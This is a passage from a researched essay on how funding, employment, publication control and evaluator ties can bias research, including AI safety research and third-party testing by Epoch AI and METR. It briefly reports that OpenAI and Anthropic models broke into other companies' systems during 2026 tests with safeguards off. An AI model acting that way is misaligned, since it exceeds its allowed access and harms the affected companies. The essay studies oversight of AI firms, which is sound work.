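| Consulting fee from an interested company | 40% | 62% | 41% |
| Research grant from an interested company | 34% | 56% | 35% |
| Private data from the company studied | 20% | 38% | 24% |
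| Author's earlier book took the same position | 12% | 25% | 13% |
| Average of all conflicts | 28% | 49% | 39% |

A sponsor's right to review a paper reduced trust more than any payment did. In the vignette that tested this, Visa had supplied data for a paper that found its business practices efficient. Trust fell by 52% when people learned that Visa could review the paper and decide which findings to publish. When Visa had waived that right, trust rose by 12%, almost entirely among economists, who presumably knew what such agreements can involve. The survey did not test the much weaker right to check a draft only for trade secrets.

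When a ride-hailing company had provided private data for a paper, trust fell by 27% if the paper favoured the industry and by 13% if it did not. People were right to distrust the unfavourable paper less, but the formula suggests they had little reason to distrust it at all. They may have worried about the data's quality or about not being able to check it.

### Why $10,000 and $1 million had similar effects

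Money reduced trust by 27% on average across two vignettes, one about a trading strategy and one about supermarket mergers. The amount made little difference. Trust in the trading study fell by 37% if the author had received a $10,000 consulting fee and by 44% if the fee was $1 million.

Barrios and colleagues argue that if people thought researchers sold their conclusions, they would have reacted much more strongly to the larger fee than to the smaller one. The small difference in their reactions fits motivated reasoning better, because even a modest fee can make a researcher want the client to be right. A fee of any size also reveals a relationship that might lead to more work.

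Another possible explanation is that each survey respondent saw only one amount, and people are often bad at judging a sum with nothing to compare it with. Mentioning money at all had a clearer effect than changing the amount. When the merger study's author had been an expert witness for a supermarket chain, trust fell by 20% if the vignette left out pay and by 36% if it included the figure of $400,000. The survey measured what readers believe, so it does not show that $10,000 biases a researcher nearly as much as $1 million.

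Economists also discounted conflicted findings less in their own specialty. A $1 million fee for the trading study reduced trust by 15% among financial economists and by 36% among specialists in industrial organisation, who study competition between firms. For the merger study, trust fell less among the industrial organisation specialists. Experts did not start out with less trust in findings from their own field, which counts against the explanation that they already expected more conflicts there. Barrios and colleagues concluded that researchers are reluctant to admit that close colleagues, and so perhaps they themselves, might be biased.

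That conclusion is plausible, and it would give AI safety researchers a reason not to rely only on each other to judge their ties. But only about 70 specialists in industrial organisation answered, and the trading vignette had six versions, so the 36% probably comes from about a dozen people. Experts may also have better grounds for believing a finding in their own field.

### Stated trust and measured bias

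The survey measured what people say about conflicts of interest, while the discount is supposed to reflect how biased the findings are. Barrios and colleagues compared the two using research on central banks' bond purchases. All the central bank studies had found a significant effect on output, compared with half of the others, so they set u at 0.5. With that value, the formula predicts that trust should fall by 16%, close to the 14.5% fall the survey found for an expert witness who had worked for the government.

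The match is weaker than it looks. The share of studies that report an effect can rise from half to all only if every study that would have found nothing reports one, so u should be 1, which makes the predicted fall 26%. The check also treats the whole difference between the two groups as bias, although it may have other causes.

In medicine, if half of independent studies favoured the drug, about 58% of sponsored studies did, which implies a u of about 0.16. With the same power and false-positive rate as before, the resulting discount is about 10% if 60% of the drugs work, but 37% if only 20% do. In the survey, trust in a favourable study of an Alzheimer's drug fell by roughly 35%. That may be an overreaction, or it may be sensible for a disease where most experimental drugs fail.

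Experts seem to discount conflicted findings less in practice than they say they would. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* (Leuz and colleagues, 2023) studied a service that recommends new research to family doctors. According to Barrios and colleagues, the service was 7% to 16.5% less likely to recommend articles with disclosed industry ties. Leuz and colleagues also found that when a journal's policy change required researchers to disclose a conflict, their earlier articles then received fewer citations. In economics, Barrios and colleagues found no significant difference in citations between conflicted and unconflicted papers. They suggest that experts may fear offending powerful colleagues. Experts may also judge a real paper by its methods, which a short vignette leaves out.

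The low response rates are a further weakness. The team told economists what the survey was about and sent most of the invitations in Zingales's name, so people who share his concerns about capture may have been more likely to reply. Economists' trust in the two science vignettes fell by about as much as the public's, and YouGov had not told its panel the subject in advance. That is reassuring, but it does not show that economists who ignored the email would have judged economics in the same way.

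Asking people directly how a conflict changes their trust also suggests to them that it should. In January 2026, the survey team added a plan for a better test to its registration, *Norms and Practices in the Disclosure of Conflicts of Interest* (2023). The team intended to recruit 20,878 Americans and show each one a single vignette, either with or without a conflict. Comparing the two groups would avoid this suggestion, but the plan did not include economists.

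### Discounting individual studies

Barrios and colleagues want literature reviews, courts and promotion committees to discount conflicted papers explicitly. They reason that researchers get the benefits of a conflict, such as fees and exclusive data, while the loss of trust harms the whole profession. They do not want to ban the relationships that create conflicts, and they did not study the benefits of those relationships. An editor at ProMarket, which requires disclosures but does not use them to exclude writers, asked in an interview whether a paper could be so conflicted that a journal should exclude it.

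A standard discount would be simple to apply but unfair to careful researchers. Someone who publishes the analysis plan in advance, shares the data and gives the sponsor no right of review would lose as much credit as someone who does none of this, which would remove a reason to take such precautions. A better way to use the formula is to estimate u for each study from the choices its authors were free to make and the sponsor's power over the result. For an AI safety test, a reader would want to know whether the testers fixed the pass mark in advance and published every result.

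Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) showed in *Most Published Research Findings Are False* that a successful replication makes a finding more likely to be true, which can offset much of the effect of bias. In the first example, the biased finding had a 39% probability of being true. If an unbiased team of the same skill confirms it, the probability rises to 91%. If the second team is as biased as the first, the probability rises only to 62%, or less if both teams make the same mistakes.

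Discounts are hardest to apply when bias passes from one paper to the next. Stucke and Bentley describe how independent researchers build on a conflicted study, and later authors cite the newer work without knowing where the idea came from. Their example is from US competition law, where more than 400 court decisions cited a standard that the Supreme Court had taken from a book by Robert Bork, but only 16 cited the book. Something similar could happen in AI safety research if a company designs a lenient test and university researchers adopt it. Their papers would understate the danger but have no conflict of interest to discount.

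## How funding and employment select which AI risks are studied

Readers who discount conflicted findings still can't account for studies that nobody carried out. A company can shift what a field believes by choosing which researchers to support, even if those researchers all work honestly. It can support researchers whose methods tend to give reassuring results, or whose subjects draw attention away from its products.

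### Industrial selection

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) argue that industry money can bias a scientific community without corrupting anyone in it. Their main example is a class of drugs for irregular heartbeats.

Most heart attacks began with an irregular heartbeat, so doctors hoped that suppressing irregular beats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown, a Harvard professor, proposed this idea in 1979 but warned that the drugs could sometimes make the problem worse. Lown's group treated only high-risk patients and judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, who were more enthusiastic, judged the drugs by whether irregular beats became rarer, which took days or weeks and cost far less.

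Drug companies funded researchers who used the quick method. They also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs. During the early 1980s the quick method became the default, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

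Morganroth held the same views before and after the companies began funding him, and industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the drugs' danger. Holman and Bruner conclude that conflicts of interest existed but were not the main cause. Winkle's case complicates that conclusion a little. When he found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. This was also selection, but it may have influenced other researchers who saw what had happened to him, making some more careful about what they looked for.

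To show that selection alone would be enough, Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which money cannot affect anyone's judgement. Twenty researchers compare a drug with no treatment. The drug is worse, with a success rate of 45% against 50% for no treatment. Each round, researchers test whichever option they think is better, then update their beliefs using their own results and those of their contacts. Their methods differ, and some make the drug look better than it is. Now and then a researcher leaves, and a newcomer learns the method of someone already there, most likely someone very productive.

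The company pays for extra tests by any researcher whose method exaggerates the drug's success rate by more than a set amount, such as three percentage points. These researchers then supply more of the evidence that others see, and they train more of the newcomers. In the simulations, this funding made the community less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding made this effect stronger. The funding made no difference if everyone used the same method.

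Adding a public funder made matters worse when it supported the most productive researchers, because some of them were productive thanks to company money. It improved matters when the funder ignored work that companies had paid for.

The model shows that selection can mislead honest researchers, but not how often it does. The simulated researchers never compare methods or run a decisive trial, as the real cardiologists eventually did. Even without company money, many of the simulated communities settled on the worse option when their methods varied widely.

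### A worked example

Suppose an AI product causes a real harm, and 100 research groups each study it once. Fifty use a method that detects the harm 80% of the time, and fifty use one that detects it 40% of the time. The first fifty report harm in 40 studies and the second fifty in 20, so 60% of all studies report it. A company then pays the second fifty to do three times as many studies. They now publish 150, of which 60 report harm. The share of all studies reporting harm falls to 50% (100 of 200), although nobody has changed a view or a result.

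Training carries the shift forward. Suppose that each generation of 100 groups learns its methods in proportion to what the previous generation published, and the company keeps tripling the output of groups that use the weaker method:

| Generation | Groups using the 80% method | Groups using the 40% method | Studies published | Studies that report harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the funding | 50 | 50 | 100 | 60% |
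| First with funding | 50 | 50 | 200 | 50% |
| Second | 25 | 75 | 250 | 44% |
| Third | 10 | 90 | 280 | 41% |

If the company stopped paying after one generation, 75 groups in the next generation would still use the weaker method. The share of studies reporting harm would stay at 50%, and a search for conflicts of interest among the new authors would find none.

A reader who knows that a method misses most real harms can correct for this by giving its reassuring results little weight. Officials and journalists who simply count studies are more likely to be misled. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) adds that a company can strengthen the effect by also selectively publicising favourable results, and that none of this requires anyone to use bad methods.

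### Hiring and training in AI safety research

AI companies can select researchers by hiring or funding them, and can also choose among outside testers. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, warn that testers might design easier tests if companies prefer testers who do. A tester who sincerely believes in short, simple tests would then get more business than one who believes in long, difficult ones.

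Much of the training in AI safety takes place outside university degrees. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. A small group of donors funds many such programmes, so their preferences can influence what new researchers learn to do.

The article's main example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, joked that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and there is free pizza. If they are right, a preference for interpretability has spread through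 the field without anyone having to change their mind. But interpretability also suits universities because, as Delaney and colleagues note, it doesn't require the largest models and it produces publishable papers.

Researchers' careers are better documented in social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. For about half of the articles, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. A tenth of the 1,210 authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with three or more of these articles were likely to have such a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. Ties were more common among the academics who edited the articles (34%)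 than among authors (21%).

This pattern is consistent with industrial selection, in which companies support a few people who become influential and then judge other people's work. However, Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that companies may instead seek out researchers who are already prominent. People who write many papers also have more chances to write one with a company employee.

### Industrial distraction

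A company can also pay for good research on a different cause of the harm. The tobacco industry did this for decades. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how it looked for research attributing smoking-related diseases to other causes and, when that was not possible, paid for basic research on cancer. It also promoted research on asbestos, which does cause lung cancer. An interview in The MIT Press Reader, *How Industry Weaponizes Science and Sows Doubt to Serve Their Agenda*, calls such work "distraction science" and "red herring research".

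The food industry shows a similar tilt. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a study which found that 40% of projects sponsored by food companies looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, while 10% looked at highly processed food. These percentages would be more informative alongside the same figures for projects without industry money.

Distraction can mislead even a perfectly rational reader. Suppose a reader thinks political polarisation has two possible causes, the design of social media platforms and the habits of their users. The reader gives each an independent 50% chance of being at work, and assumes that either alone would produce polarisation and that nothing else would. On seeing that polarisation has risen, the reader should raise both probabilities to 67% (0.5/0.75). A sound study then proves that users' habits are a cause. That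 fully explains the rise, so the probability for platform design falls back to 50%. If nobody funds an equally good study of platform design, it will stay there.

Social media companies have supported a lot of research on users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) describe a Facebook study that argued users were more responsible for polarisation than the company's algorithm. Google, Facebook and Twitter also funded or assisted research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false posts.

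The 2026 study tested whether this shows up in the research as a whole. It sorted the 295 articles into five topics by the sources they cited. Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, much of which consisted of experiments with false headlines, and rare in research on how platforms work. There were nearly twice as many articles on sharing misinformation as on how platforms work, but they received about half as many citations each on average.

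The pattern is consistent with distraction, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether company support changed what researchers studied or went to people who were already studying users. A technology company might also fund research on labels because it wants labels that work.

### What companies and universities study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest comparison of AI research topics. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The study credits each institution on a joint paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

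The team used keywords and then an AI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The model sorted these by title and abstract into eight topics, including alignment, testing and evaluation, interpretability, ethics and bias, and risks that arise once the public is using a system. Companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for universities. But company research concentrated on alignment and testing, which mostly take place before a model's release.

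Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. It includes work on whether a model treats people differently by race, gender or income, for example in medical triage or hiring. According to the paper's summary, only academics now study this, but the main text describes the subject as "far more prominent" in academic work. The main text's wording is safer, because the charts leave out any topic on which an institution had fewer than about ten papers.

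Strauss and colleagues studied deployment by searching all the generative AI papers for keywords in eight high-stakes areas. The table gives their counts, along with rates calculated from their totals of 1,527 company papers and 3,578 academic papers.

| Area | Company papers | Academic papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 academic papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
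| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Together, these areas made up 4% of company papers and 6% of academic ones. Strauss and colleagues emphasise how low the company figure is, but the academic figure is almost as low, which is a problem for any purely corporate explanation. University researchers aren't selling chatbots, so if commercial interests were the main reason for neglecting these subjects, universities should have studied them much more than companies did.

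Relative to their output, companies published about twice as often as universities on errors and invented facts, which makes commercial sense because customers want accurate answers. The two rates were about the same for persuasion and flattery, which might make a product more profitable. Most of the academic lead comes from medicine, misinformation and finance. Universities have medical and business schools, so they would probably lead in medicine and finance whatever the companies did.

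The keyword counts are also rough. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers were about safety or reliability, so many of the others probably describe uses of AI rather than its dangers. The search would also miss a paper on a deployed system if the paper used none of the keywords. Strauss and colleagues belong to a project that campaigns for AI companies to disclose more. They conclude that companies should open their usage data to researchers, though their figures are also consistent with other conclusions.

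A later and much larger count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), used AI models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 72% dealt with interpretability, red-teaming or training models to behave as intended. Fewer than 1% used evidence from deployed systems, compared with about 5% of ethics papers. Only eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

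That is partly because Silva and Oduro adopted the narrow meaning of safety found in AI companies' own policies, so most work on social bias counted as ethics. But only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were about biological weapons, deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous abilities, or ways to control a system that cannot be trusted, even though companies' safety policies concentrate on dangers of this kind. If funders had pulled conference research away from present harms and towards catastrophes, there should be more of these papers. However, the count misses research that appears only on company websites or online forums, where much of this work is published.

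### Other reasons for the same pattern

Delaney and colleagues tried to explain AI companies' choices of safety research by what the companies had to gain. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group (39%) was about training models with human feedback, which makes a chatbot safer but also much more helpful. Only 4% dealt with AI systems that seek power, and solving that problem could make a product less useful. But 24% were about mechanistic interpretability, where they saw only weak or indirect commercial benefits. They suggested that this research might reflect Anthropic's history and values, since Anthropic wrote most of those papers. Profit therefore explains part of the pattern, and staff values may explain another part.

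Companies may also focus on research that only they have the access to do. They can examine the internals of their most capable models and change how they train them, so it is natural for them to work on alignment. But they also have the best access to deployed systems, so access doesn't explain why they publish so little about those. They may study deployed systems privately. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that staff avoided some projects because they did not expect the company to let them publish the results. Access explains the universities' record better, since outsiders lack the usage data. The companies' control of data could therefore be limiting what both groups publish about deployed systems, for different reasons.

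Access is a less convincing explanation in social media research. Only the companies can run experiments across a whole platform, so if access were the explanation, their collaborations with academics should be most common in studies of how platforms work. Company ties were rarest in those studies, although researchers could study some aspects of platforms with public data.

Researchers also sort themselves by interest. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, and found that 83% of collaborations were within one of the two fields. But the fields overlap, since about half of the authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both. People who worry about loss of control may choose companies because the most capable models are there, while people who worry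 about discrimination may choose universities. Topics would then differ by employer even if no employer influenced what its researchers studied.

Academic incentives also influence which topics researchers study, even without pressure from companies. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 researchers, most of them at universities, and found that the main obstacles to research with human subjects were lack of time, money and participants. Technical researchers also tended to value such research less, and many respondents described tensions with mentors or institutions. Running a model through an automatic test is quicker than following its users for a year, and 94% of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted relied on automatic measurements. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that computer security researchers may similarly have too little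 incentive to work on defending AI systems compared with attacking them.

Researchers can misjudge why they chose a topic. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that studies disagree about whether industry ties skew academic research, and that surveys and interviews can miss outside influences that researchers do not notice. For example, a professor may sincerely say that there was no time to study deployed systems, without noticing that a company grant influenced the choice by making another project easier to start.

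### Data that would separate the explanations

Following the same researchers over time would help most in telling whether funders and employers influence what researchers study or select people already working on those topics. If researchers change topics after a grant or a new job, the money or the employer probably influenced them. Holman and Bruner made this kind of comparison for Morganroth, looking at his methods before and after he worked with industry, but one person's case is not enough to judge a field.

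Funders could also release anonymous records of the applications they reject. These would show whether research on deployed systems is scarce because funders reject most proposals or because few researchers apply. Few applications would point to researchers' interests, their rewards or their lack of data. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one would show what effect the money had, because the two groups should otherwise be similar.

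A company could easily test whether lack of data keeps outside researchers from studying deployed systems by sharing its usage records with them. A sharp rise in such studies would mean that it had. If little changed, academic rewards or researchers' own interests would be more likely causes. Companies could also list every safety project they start, including those they never publish, so that outsiders could tell a neglected risk from one that a company has studied privately.

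A simpler improvement would be to record who funded each paper. Strauss and colleagues sorted papers by the authors' institutions, so a Google-funded Stanford paper counts as academic, and Silva and Oduro did not sort papers by funder. The earlier data already list the funders named in AI papers' acknowledgements. Adding topic labels to those data would show whether academics with company grants study different risks from colleagues without them.

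## How companies control access, publication and outside evaluation

Even when researchers choose a risky topic and study it honestly, the company that owns the data or the model may decide how much of their work others see. It can also decide what outside testers may examine and publish.

### From a question to a publication

Before the public can read a finding about a product's harms, a manager has to approve the research question, the company has to hold or collect the data, reviewers have to clear the draft, and somebody has to decide that it is worth publishing. If any of these steps doesn't happen, the public won't see the finding, even though nobody has falsified anything.

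A company that collects no data on a harm has no findings to publish about it, whatever its reason for not collecting the data. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children, including children who used its virtual-reality headsets. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the employees reported that Meta had deleted evidence of harm, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children because of regulatory concerns. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. That may be true, since US law restricts what companies can collect about young children without a parent's consent.

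Companies also review their researchers' drafts before publication. They have ordinary reasons to do this, such as catching errors and protecting customers' data, but the same reviewers can ask for a softer conclusion or refuse approval. In 2020 Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led a team on AI ethics, to withdraw an unpublished paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. Google said the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru objected and soon lost her job. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper came out in 2021 anyway. Two of its authors worked at the University of Washington and did not need Google's permission.

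Companies can also publish mainly work that reflects well on them. Facebook employees published a study in which hate speech fell after the platform banned several key accounts, though it was also falling on other platforms at the time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published Facebook study of a measure that had failed, although the company had presumably tried other measures. Readers therefore can't tell whether this was Facebook's first attempt or the first that seemed to work.

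Even the standard of proof can vary between studies. In one study of well-being, Meta researchers counted a benefit as statistically significant if its p-value was below 0.1, a more lenient threshold than the usual 0.05. In later work with academics, they found that leaving Facebook before the 2020 election reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. After correcting for testing many outcomes at once, the team got a p-value of 0.076 and did not count the effect as significant. The correction was good practice, but the corrected p-value would still have met the threshold Meta had used for benefits.

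Small losses at each point can leave the public record skewed toward reassuring findings, even if no single reviewer blocks very much. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a company's researchers could produce 100 reassuring findings and 100 troubling ones. If each of four points lets through 95% of the reassuring findings and 80% of the troubling ones, about 81 reassuring findings reach the public but only 41 troubling ones.

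Hiscott writes in *Smokescreen* (2025) that AI research was fairly open for decades but has become much more secretive since 2020. AI companies still publish many safety tests, but even an accurate test may not reflect how a model is used if it covers a different version. Gioino reports in *We can't trust them completely* (2026) a warning from Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI that companies often run models internally without the safeguards that the public versions have. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that safeguards were off when their models broke into other companies' systems during tests in 2026.

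### OpenAI's departing staff

An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can resign and explain why, unless a contract forbids it. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed. The practice dated to at least 2019. It became public because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign and shared the details.

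OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares and that the company had never taken any back. OpenAI dropped the terms and told most former employees it would not hold them to their promises. Anthropic had used similar terms in some severance agreements and said in July 2024 that it was removing them too.

These terms threatened people's wealth, which made it harder to learn why a paper had not appeared, although they did not stop anyone from publishing one. The staff who had stayed longest and seen the most would usually have had the most shares to lose.

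The best-known complaint about OpenAI's control of research comes from Tom Cunningham, who left its economics team in September 2025. In a farewell message, he wrote that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one colleague had also left. DigiconAsia's *Economist's real reason for resignation from big tech AI firm revealed* (2025) adds that the company had reportedly scaled back studies of which jobs were vulnerable to AI.

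Soon after Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff in a memo that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on hard subjects, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. Kwon did not think OpenAI should avoid such subjects, but he argued that a company that releases AI into the world, unlike a research institute, also has to take responsibility for what happens next.

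All these accounts rely on one Wired report, which cited four unnamed sources. Nobody has published a list of blocked papers, so it is impossible to say whether OpenAI suppressed a particular finding or merely preferred other projects. OpenAI did publish some of the team's work, including a study of how people use ChatGPT that Cunningham co-wrote. He now works for the testing charity METR, according to its *Tom Cunningham* page. Kwon's argument is reasonable for a company but makes its research harder to trust, because a team that must offer a solution with every problem will be slow to publish problems that have no profitable solution.

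### Meta's study of the 2020 election

Working with academics can make a company's research more credible, but the company may still set the terms. For the 2020 US election, Meta let university researchers study its users and run experiments on Facebook and Instagram, such as changing the order of posts. Michael Wagner, an academic who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, called the arrangement "independence by permission". The two academics who led the outside team already had ties to Meta. They could choose colleagues only from people who had taken part in Social Science One, an earlier data-sharing programme. Meta employees worked alongside them, and Meta had to approve every experiment.

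The earlier programme had already shown the risks of relying on a company's data. Researchers waited almost two years for the data. After several papers had come out, it emerged that nearly half of the users whose political leanings were known were missing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that this was deliberate, but the researchers had no other data to check Meta's against.

In the election project, the researchers registered their plans in advance and offered this as assurance that they had not hidden any results. They could still change the plans, however, and one study disclosed three dozen changes. A more serious problem was that Meta had temporarily changed the platform, with 63 measures against harmful content in force during the study period. Later work found that these measures reduced the amount of such content. If the researchers compared Facebook's normal feed with an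 alternative while it had less harmful content than usual, the normal feed would look less harmful than it usually was.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the measures to putting air filters on factories only while someone is measuring the pollution. The comparison is a little unfair, because Meta had good reason to limit false claims during an election whether or not anyone was studying it. They also call the measures secret, although Facebook had announced some temporary steps in November 2020. But when the papers came out, they did not disclose the measures or their effects, so reviewers and editors could not take them into account. The experiments may have been accurate about Facebook in late 2020 but misleading about an ordinary month.

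Meta has since agreed to give four laboratories data on teenage users, in a project with the Center for Open Science, a charity that promotes transparent research. The laboratories are not allowed to ask which posts the teenagers saw or shared. Meta's own research found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with poor body image saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Not letting the laboratories ask about posts may protect the teenagers' privacy, but it also prevents outsiders from testing the most worrying explanation that Meta's staff have found.

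### Rating agencies and evaluators

Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test AI companies' models or check their safety claims. They do not need an employer's approval for their conclusions, but they may depend on the company in other ways. Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, are a well-known example of this problem in finance. Investors paid for the ratings until about 1970, when the agencies began to charge the issuers, the companies and banks that sell the bonds. An issuer could then approach several agencies and hire the most generous. After the 2008 crisis, a US government commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

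That failure doesn't prove that the fees were to blame. The agencies may have relied on poor models, as Darrell Duffie argued. Better evidence comes from the 1970s, because Moody's started charging issuers a few years before Standard & Poor's did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were still paying it. After it began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where the agency had more to gain, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

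An AI company can have similar power over an evaluator without paying a fee. It chooses who tests its models, supplies the evidence and can end the arrangement. An evaluator that loses access to unreleased models loses much of its influence, and a more agreeable rival may take its place. The comparison is weaker for a charity with independent donors, because it can survive without the company's cooperation, while a rating agency could not survive without issuers.

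OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024 to test AI models. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. On 20 December, it announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, when earlier models had solved no more than 2%. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding in its paper only after that announcement. In January 2025, a contractor complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

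Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that the lack of openness was a mistake. The contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch would hold back some problems as a check.

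The public version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power and a different set of problems in its own test, and that the public version was not the same model OpenAI had tested, so the lower score is not evidence that OpenAI cheated. But few people who read about the 25% score in December knew that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the answers. Epoch's *Funders* page now lists donations of $70,000 or more. The list is useful, but it is not designed to show payments for commissioned work, such as OpenAI's payment for the test.

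### METR's money and other ties

METR takes no money from AI companies, and it now also refuses donations from employees of the leading ones and donations made at their direction. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had described a looser rule, under which METR was open to gifts from companies' employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR can now afford to refuse this money because it raised commitments of about $71 million, mostly from philanthropy, in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates* page.

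METR still gets free use of the companies' models, which it needs for research and engineering as well as testing. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules for financial auditors, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges also notes that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has.

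Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve fully because evaluators rely on the company for access to unreleased models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment in October 2026, and Anthropic could require redactions of some sensitive findings.

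### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed test of this kind of arrangement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for more than eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

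*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the terms on which Anthropic gave METR access to internal information. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal figures on training, but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, such a right of review reduced readers' trust more than any payment did.

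METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The main published evidence is an index that combines many tests of ability, on which Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4 times. A reader with only these figures could reasonably infer a smaller speed-up than METR did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR to be hinting that the redacted evidence was stronger.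 He would have liked fewer redactions but thought they were worth accepting if the alternative was no report.

METR had secured the right to say when Anthropic redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they seldom do when a company reviews its own staff's work. They still can't check the missing evidence, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

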